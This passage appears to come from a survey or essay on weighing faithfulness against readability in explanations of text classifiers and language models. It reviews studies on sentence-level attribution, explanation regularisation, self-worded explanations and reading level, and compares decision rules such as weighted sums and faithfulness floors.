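Scoring whole sentences instead of words can make an attribution more accurate. For example, the toy classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if both "not" and "bad" occur and 0.1 otherwise. Erasing either word lowers the probability by 0.8, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to 1.6, twice the effect of erasing both. If both words are in the same sentence, a score of 0.8 for that sentence exactly predicts the effect of removing it. The method doesn't have to divide the credit between the two words, because they interact within the sentence. But the reader no longer learns which words in the sentence mattered.

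A fair erasure test of this loss would remove the same number of words for both methods. If the limit is 20 words, a word-level method can choose the 20 most influential words anywhere in the prompt, whereas a sentence-level method may have to use all 20 on one sentence. The word-level method should therefore have higher comprehensiveness if its scores are accurate. The restaurant example from *CafGa* fits this expectation, since separating the relevant phrases from their sentences raised its erasure-based score, but it is only one prompt.

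Recent work has mostly compared methods that all select whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) argues for sentences on the grounds that a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a single token is ambiguous without its context. The paper's method, ESCI, is for commercial models that return only text. It trains a network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, then uses that network to train a second one that selects the prompt sentences responsible for a given response sentence. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, but explaining a new prompt takes none. The paper's version of LIME needs up to 1,000 queries per prompt.

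They tested the method on biographies that a language model wrote from lists of simple facts. For a chosen sentence in a biography, they gave the model either the selected facts alone or all the other facts, and measured how well its output supported that sentence. The difference between the two results is the faithfulness gap, and a larger gap is better. The table shows the gap for Llama-3.1-8B with three measures of support: whether newly written text entails the sentence, how similar the new text is to it, and the probability the model assigns to the original sentence.

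| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME for sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own importance ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching selects the facts whose wording most resembles the sentence, without using the model, yet it has by far the largest gap in log-probability. In this task, the fact a person would obviously point to is usually also the one the model's output depends on, so an explanation can be both plausible and faithful. But the model had instructions to use only the listed facts. If the model could also draw on information from its training, similar wording would be weaker evidence that it had used a particular fact.

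Rezaee and colleagues also tested methods that score tokens, after adding up the token scores within each sentence. With Gemma-2-9B, ESCI had an entailment gap of 0.228, compared with 0.160 for a gradient-based version of SHAP. This may show that adding up token scores is a poor way to rank sentences. The test can't show whether sentences are a worse unit than words, because every method had to keep or remove whole sentences. The methods could also select different numbers of sentences, which affects the gap.

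It is also unclear whether readers benefit from scoring by sentence. The simulated reader in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did best when given only the most influential sentence. If people respond the same way, scoring by sentence might be worth some loss of detail. The missing experiment would use one language model and one attribution method to score the same prompts by word and by sentence, erase equal amounts of text in both cases, and ask people to predict the effect of changes to the prompt.

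### Training for agreement with people

Another approach is to train a model so that its attributions match the words that people marked. This is a requirement of plausibility more than readability, but it has the same appeal, because readers need less effort to accept an explanation that highlights what they expected. Researchers call it explanation regularisation. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta),$$

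where the first term is the usual classification error, the second measures how far the model's attributions differ from a human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The hope is that the model will learn to rely on sensible evidence and so do better on unfamiliar texts.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this happens. They used one attribution method to guide the training of a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier on SST-2, then examined the classifier with that method and others. If the classifier really relies more on the marked words, the other methods should also give those words higher scores.

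The guiding methods included attention in the last layer and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The researchers tried both ordinary joint training and a constrained version that forces the explanation error close to its minimum. ALTI and DecompX, which were not used in training, trace how the network combines information from different tokens. The first four number columns of the table show agreement with the human rationales on SST-2, where 100 is perfect. The last two give the classifier's F1 score on SST-2 and on IMDb, which it had not seen in training. All figures are averages, with F1 averaged over 15 training runs.

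| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.36 | 91.20 |
| Last-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.33 | 91.87 |
| Last-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.45 | 90.65 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.09 | 91.88 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.11 | 89.19 |

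Joint training with last-layer attention makes the highlights agree much better with the words people marked, and the classifier does slightly better on IMDb. But the scores from rollout and DecompX barely change, and those from ALTI rise only a little. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier still relies on much the same words as before. The highlights are therefore more plausible but no better as evidence about the model. By the last layer, each word's vector already contains information from other words, so training can direct the final attention weights to the marked words without changing where the information came from.

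Constrained training with rollout, by contrast, made all the methods give the marked words much higher scores, which suggests that the classifier did rely on them more. However, its F1 score fell by 3.3 points on SST-2 and by about 2 on IMDb. Guiding the training with gradient times input under the same constraint was worse, and on Movie Reviews the average F1 dropped from 91.0 to 75.8, with very large differences between runs. Joint training with rollout avoided this loss only because it hardly changed the attributions.

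This experiment found two ways to make highlights agree with people. One changed the highlights but apparently not the evidence behind the predictions, and the other changed the evidence and lowered accuracy. The conclusion about the evidence is indirect, since it relies on other attribution methods, which may also be flawed. The human rationales for SST-2 also came from applying a rule to existing annotations, not from people marking the reasons for each label. Still, the results are a good reason to check a trained-in explanation with a method not used in the training.

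#### Optimising faithfulness at the same time

Training for plausibility alone can produce misleading highlights, so an obvious remedy is to train for faithfulness too. *UNIREX* (2021) describes a framework that does this by training a classifier together with an extractor that selects the rationale. The training simultaneously reduces wrong predictions, unfaithful rationales, and rationales that differ from human ones. Developers can choose the kind of extractor and how to measure each error.

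A good result from this kind of training needs careful interpretation because reducing the faithfulness error also changes the classifier. Suppose a classifier relies equally on "great" and "superb" in a review, but annotators marked only "great". A rationale with both words would be faithful but would agree less with the annotators. Training can instead make the classifier respond less to "superb", so that the rationale "great" becomes faithful as well as plausible.

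This is legitimate if the developers intend to use the new classifier and it is accurate enough. It differs from the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built, which inflated the scores without changing how the classifier treats full texts. But it doesn't help explain an existing model. A plausible and faithful explanation of a retrained system wouldn't show a bank why its present system rejected an application. The evidence that the present system uses is fixed, so a faithful explanation can match human reasoning only as far as the system itself does.

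The same distinction applies to the FRESH results, which show that developers can build a classifier that uses continuous rationales and lose little accuracy. This doesn't establish that continuous phrases can faithfully explain an ordinary classifier, a question Ju and colleagues examined in their ablation.

### Explanations that a language model words itself

A large language model can name its evidence and write an explanation that uses it. Users can request the style they find easiest to read, without retraining the model. But the request becomes part of the prompt, so it may affect more than the style.

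*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines a common requirement, that explanations be in English. Companies often receive messages in many languages but want English explanations for their analysts. The researchers translated e-SNLI, FEVER and the hate speech dataset HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for a label, evidence copied word for word from the input, and a short explanation. The explanation had to be in the input's language in one condition and in English in the other. The input and the language of the evidence stayed the same, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

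The model's choice of evidence still changed with the language of the explanation. In one Hindi example, the premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that she used an umbrella because of the rain. With a Hindi explanation, the model cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking the two phrases changed its label. With an English explanation, it cited only the rain, and masking that phrase did not change the label.

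Banerjee and colleagues scored the evidence by masking either the cited words or everything else and counting how often the model's label changed. Comprehensiveness is high if masking the cited words often changes the label, and sufficiency is good if masking everything else rarely does. Each cell in the table gives Qwen's result with an explanation in the input language, then with one in English. The last column is the token F1 between the cited words and the human rationale.

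| Dataset and language | Label changed, cited words masked | Label changed, all else masked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.747 → 0.613 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| e-SNLI, Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.659 → 0.591 | 0.597 → 0.516 |
| FEVER, Hindi | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.666 → 0.388 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| FEVER, Chinese | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.876 → 0.611 | 0.255 → 0.198 |
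| HateXplain, Bengali | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.726 → 0.668 | 0.359 → 0.280 |

Comprehensiveness was lower with English explanations in all 24 combinations of dataset, language and model, and 19 of the differences were statistically significant. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain this. For Qwen on the Hindi version of e-SNLI, the difference was 0.258, while scores across five rewordings of the prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Asking for the explanation before the evidence made no significant difference.

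Sufficiency, however, improved in all 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the two changes together as a sign of rationalisation, in which the cited words neatly justify the label but the model could have reached it without them. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible if the instruction to explain in English stays in the prompt during the masking test. The model may then change its label less often whichever words are masked, which would lower comprehensiveness and improve sufficiency even if the cited words were equally good. Masking the same number of random words under both instructions would help separate the two explanations.

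Agreement with people rose in 16 of the 24 combinations and fell in the other eight, so the drop in comprehensiveness often came with a gain in plausibility. On HateXplain, agreement fell as often as it rose. In a Chinese example from that dataset, a slur had determined the label. The model's Chinese explanation included the slur, but its English explanation left it out.

Results for individual texts were more varied. With Qwen on e-SNLI, English explanations improved agreement and worsened comprehensiveness in about 41% of cases, worsened both in 22%, and improved both in 7%. On HateXplain, they worsened both in 51% of cases and improved both in 4%. The cases where both improved were mainly factual claims with a name and a date. For example, for the claim that Rabindranath Tagore won the Nobel Prize in 1913, the model cited nearly the same words in both conditions, and masking them changed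 the label each time.

The English explanations clearly help analysts who can't read the original, but the study did not measure how much better those analysts understood the model. Three bilingual annotators per language did rate how convincing the explanations were, and their ratings correlated with the agreement scores at 0.67. It might be possible to keep most of the benefit without the loss of faithfulness by having the model choose its evidence and write its explanation in the input language, then translating the result in a separate step. Translation might introduce errors, but it couldn't change which words the model had cited.

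#### Writing for a chosen reading level

Users can also ask for simpler language. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) told four language models to explain their predictions in three sentences to a student in sixth grade, middle school, high school or college. The models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenChat 7B and Llama-3 8B. The tasks included checking medical claims, detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

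The requested reading level changed scores on standard readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length and syllable counts, but by less than the researchers had aimed for. The requested level usually had little effect on accuracy. On HateXplain, Llama-3's accuracy stayed between 50.3% and 51.4% at all four levels. The main exception was another dataset of abusive messages, where Llama-3's accuracy fell from 60.6% at college level to 55.6% at sixth-grade level. Mistral and Mixtral showed similar declines, but their figures are less reliable because many of their answers on some datasets were in the wrong format and were left out.

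Human readers hardly noticed the differences between reading levels. Five annotators read 200 explanations from Mistral and Llama-3 and identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. Their average ratings ranged from 2.94 to 3.03 for coherence on a four-point scale, and from 2.80 to 2.94 for informativeness. High-school and middle-school explanations did slightly better than the simplest and most complex ones, but the annotators agreed too little for these differences to mean much.

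After reading the explanations, the annotators agreed with the model's label 78.3% of the time, although both models were right on only about half of this dataset. Some of this gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as hate speech, but it also suggests that the explanations persuaded annotators whether or not the label was correct.

Hsu and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They assumed that the reading level requested in the prompt changes only the wording of a model's explanation, not how the model makes its decision about a text. The stable accuracy is consistent with this, but accuracy was also stable in the experiment with English explanations, where the cited evidence changed. Researchers could test the assumption by asking the models to copy their evidence from the input at each reading level, then masking that evidence, as Banerjee and colleagues did for each language.

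## How should readability be weighed against faithfulness?

Researchers disagree about how to weigh readability against faithfulness when the more readable of two explanations is less faithful, and about whether one answer can suit every use. Much of their debate concerns plausibility, but it also applies to readability, because an explanation that people understand quickly can easily mislead them.

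### Measuring them separately

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and to evaluate the two separately. They accept that each is useful for some purposes, but worry that people may need one and unknowingly get the other. Suppose the judge in their reoffending example reads an explanation that cites earlier convictions, but the model relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge may accept the prediction because the stated reason is proper, whereas an odd explanation would have raised suspicion. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

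Since no approximation of a model is perfectly faithful, "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" calls for a way to tell when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". It suggests grading methods by model and task, because a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Researchers could also grade by input, down to single texts. A method that averages 0.60 might score 0.60 on every text, or 1.0 on six texts out of ten and 0 on the other four. In the second case, the method would be very useful to anyone who could tell which texts it explains well.

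Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition to later research, so they don't say how much faithfulness is enough. The answer also depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb, moving film" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing "superb" leaves the probability at 0.9, because "moving" is enough, but removing "film" lowers it to 0.7, so comprehensiveness favors "film". The classifier gives "superb" alone 0.7 and "film" alone 0.1, so sufficiency favors "superb".

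| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.2 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.8 |

"Film" is the more faithful explanation by comprehensiveness, but "superb" is by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test has to be wrong. Both check whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, but that general requirement leaves several choices open: which altered texts to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Anyone choosing a test has to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. Requiring a certain level of faithfulness therefore means little without specifying the test.

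### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Even a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* cites Liao and Vaughan (2023), who say a good explanation must at least be relatively faithful, understandable to its user, and useful for the user's goals. The paper adds that how much each criterion matters depends on the application. For example, faithfulness matters greatly in a system that helps doctors with diagnosis, because a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. DeYoung and colleagues also say that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use.

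The strongest objection is that an explanation can help or please people for the wrong reasons. As the imagined heat map with highlighted punctuation showed, users can make better decisions with explanations that are false by design. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes how this could affect a whole field. People understand models better and trust them more when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, explanations that match them can still score well in user evaluations. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods with the best scores, so explanations may gradually come to confirm what people already believe, without anyone intending it.

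Much of this objection no longer applies if readers are asked to predict how the model will respond to a changed text. But many users have a different goal, such as deciding whether to accept an answer, and their success at that is weaker evidence that the attribution is faithful.

### Optimising both together

Developers can also put both qualities into the training objective. *UNIREX* adds a faithfulness error and a plausibility error to the usual prediction error, each multiplied by its own weight. These weights set the trade-off between the errors. The researchers tried several weights and kept those with the best combined score on validation data. By default, that score counts accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility equally, so the choice of evaluation score also affected training. The paper allows the score to use unequal weights when one quality matters more.

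Herman considers adding what the user expects to the objective. The penalty is

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \bigl(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the output the user expects, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}$ is the output the explanation implies, and $C_{\text{user}}$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model's output is 0.9 and the user expects 0.3. If the objective adds this penalty to the squared error between explanation and model, and $C_{\text{user}}$ is 1, the best explanation implies an output of 0.6. It misstates the model by 0.3 in order to move closer to a mistaken user. Herman also points out practical problems: developers may omit something that affects understanding, it is expensive to find out what users know, and objectives with several goals can be hard to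 optimise.

A more basic objection is that training improves whatever the faithfulness term measures, while the readability term makes the result look like a good explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* criticises a system from the AI company Anthropic on similar grounds. One network describes a language model's internal state in English, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a penalty for drifting from the original writing style helps keep the descriptions fluent.

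A description might contain the claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, so the second can be false with little or no effect on the score. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training. This problem comes from using reconstruction as a stand-in for truth, and any system trained on a poor measure of faithfulness would have it too. *UNIREX* uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do depend on how the model responds to changes but have the same weaknesses as other erasure tests.

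### Simplifying only the display

Herman also proposes that researchers work in two separate steps, first producing the most faithful explanation they can and then adapting it to its readers. For example, they might fit a decision tree with 40 levels to a model's outputs and then remove everything below the tenth level. Automatic tests can evaluate the first step, so researchers need human readers only to evaluate the second.

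A text attribution method could group words whether or not they are adjacent and rely on the layout to make the groups readable, as HE's rows are meant to do. The bar charts that Schuff and colleagues tested are a clearer example because they left the scores unchanged.

However, few simplifications affect only the display. Removing 30 levels of a tree or showing only three words from a ranking of twenty also removes information about the model, so the reader gets a less faithful explanation than the one the researchers tested. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019) suggests measuring both faithfulness and interpretability before and after an explanation is tailored to a particular person.

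Readability also affects the first step. Herman asks for the most faithful explanation of a given type, such as a decision tree, and researchers choose that type partly because people can read it. Attributions score words for the same reason. Separating the steps therefore leaves the conflict in place, but it shows how much faithfulness each simplification loses. This approach seems the best starting point when the model can't be retrained.

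### Choosing between two methods

Suppose an evaluation has found the following:

| Method | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Readability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.52 | 4.1 |

Neither method is better on both measures, so the choice depends on a decision rule. A weighted sum gives faithfulness a weight $w$ and readability a weight $1-w$. If A leads by $\Delta F$ in faithfulness and B leads by $\Delta R$ in readability, A wins when

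$$w > \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta R + \Delta F}.$$

Rescaling readability from 1–5 to 0–1 gives A a score of 0.55 and B a score of 0.775. B then leads by 0.225 in readability and A by 0.08 in faithfulness, so A wins only if faithfulness gets more than about 74% of the weight. Other scales give very different thresholds, so this figure doesn't show that choosing A requires an extreme preference for faithfulness.

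| Scale | A's lead in faithfulness | B's lead in readability | Weight needed for A to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability left at 1 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 92% |
| Readability rescaled to 0–1 | 0.08 | 0.225 | 74% |
| Readability divided by 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Both rescaled so that the worse method gets 0 and the better gets 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Readability rescaled to 0–1, faithfulness rescaled between attainable limits of 0.40 and 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.225 | 41% |

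The explanations are the same in every row. With equal weights, B wins in the first three rows, A and B tie in the fourth, and A wins in the last. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement such as "we gave both qualities equal weight" unless they also know the scales.

The fourth row follows the scoring in *UNIREX*, which rescales each measure between the worst and best of the methods compared. A method that nobody would choose can therefore change the result. With equal weights, B beats A by 0.90 to 0.59 if the comparison includes a poor method with a faithfulness of 0.20 and a readability of 3.0. If the poor method has 0.50 and 1.0 instead, A beats B by 0.85 to 0.60.

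A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose method C has a faithfulness of 0.56 and a readability of 3.5. Neither A nor B is better than C on both measures, but no choice of weights gives C the highest sum on the 0–1 scale. C beats A only if faithfulness has less than about 65% of the weight, and C beats B only if faithfulness has more than about 79%.

A more serious problem is that a weighted sum rewards readability even when the explanation is false, and making a false explanation easier to read can do harm. With 74% of the weight on faithfulness, a perfectly readable explanation with a faithfulness of 0 scores 0.26, while an unreadable one with a faithfulness of 0.30 scores 0.22. Multiplying faithfulness by readability would give both explanations 0, which is also right for the unreadable one because it informs nobody. The product favours B over A, by 0.40 to 0.33, but this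 result depends on where each scale has its zero.

A faithfulness floor excludes every method that scores below a minimum for faithfulness, however readable it is, and people then choose the most readable of the rest. With a floor of 0.55, B fails, so they choose A, or C if it is available, because C passes and is more readable than A. With a floor of 0.50, they choose B. A floor of 0.65 excludes all three, in which case the right decision may be to show no explanation.

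A minimum faithfulness score, or floor, excludes the same methods however researchers scale readability, but they still have to choose its value. A floor of 0.55 on a raw comprehensiveness score might be easy to meet for one model and unattainable for another. A method that scores 0.549 also fails while one that scores 0.551 passes, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. Still, a floor seems better than a weighted sum when an unfaithful explanation could cause harm, because extra readability can't make up for a score below the floor.

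### Debugging, auditing and helping a lay user

A developer debugging a model wants to know what caused its mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation can hide the cause and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing. This favours faithfulness over readability. Developers can also tolerate explanations that are hard to read, because they know the system and have time to study it.

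But developers can usually check an explanation by editing the text and running the model again, so a wrong one may waste only a few minutes. Suppose A identifies a real fault in six cases out of ten and takes three minutes per case, including the check, while B identifies one in five cases out of ten and takes two minutes. In an hour, the developer finds 12 faults with A and 15 with B. (These rates are assumed separately from any faithfulness scores, since a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of explanations are right.) B's speed doesn't help with a kind of fault it always misses, such as one that involves distant words. A sensible developer might use B first, then A for the cases that remain unexplained.

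Auditing a consequential decision requires a minimum level of faithfulness. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look like principled reasoning while hiding bias. The minimum should apply to the explanation of the decision under review, because a method that is faithful on average can still give a defendant a wrong explanation. This makes it important to grade faithfulness for each input. If neither A nor B meets the minimum for that decision, the auditor should report that there is no adequate explanation.

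The auditor also has to choose a suitable test. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases and found that its performance with the extracted rationales did not match their faithfulness scores. The paper explains that performance depends only on the labels the classifier assigns, whereas the faithfulness tests use its confidence.

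Readability also matters in audits. In the United States, lenders that reject a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a bank's proposed procedure, which compares notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list. They conclude that the legal setting justifies some parts of this procedure but does not settle others. A notice has to be short enough to understand, so the lender should test the faithfulness of both the list the applicant receives and the full set of scores behind it.

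For a lay user, readability deserves more weight because an explanation that is hard to follow may have no effect. But lay users are less able to notice an unfaithful explanation, so a minimum level of faithfulness is still necessary. If a minimum of 0.50 is defensible, B is the better choice. Sun's thesis includes a method for explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. The version that kept closer to the extracted evidence was more faithful, but people rated the looser version more helpful, so choosing by ratings alone would have selected the less faithful explanations.

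Another study in the thesis suggests that lay users may need to see the evidence as well as a better explanation. Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could open two passages of evidence. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants also found the explanations useful, but neither type was significantly more useful. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct, B might work best as a guide to the source text, where they can check the claim directly.

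### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of both faithfulness and readability should follow the "results board" of DeYoung and colleagues and give the separate results before any combined score. To apply their own weights or floor, readers need:

- The faithfulness test, including the erasure rule, the cuts and the reason for choosing that test. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should both appear, since they can disagree.
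- The original scores and the limits of each scale, with the score of a random ranking and, where researchers can estimate them, the highest and lowest attainable scores.
- The spread of faithfulness scores across texts, so that readers can see how many explanations fall below their own floor.
- Who judged readability, what they were asked, and whether they could predict the model's response to a changed text.
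- Scores for the explanation as people saw it and for the version before simplification.
- Intervals for the differences between methods, calculated from the same texts.

If researchers publish a combined score, they should also give the weight on faithfulness at which the preferred method changes. For A and B, scored on the 0–1 scale, that weight is 74%. If the interval for A's lead in faithfulness ran from 0.02 to 0.14, the weight could be from 62% to 92%. Someone who puts 95% of the weight on faithfulness could then choose A with some confidence, and someone who weights the two equally could choose B, but the evaluation would not settle the choice for someone who puts 75% on faithfulness.
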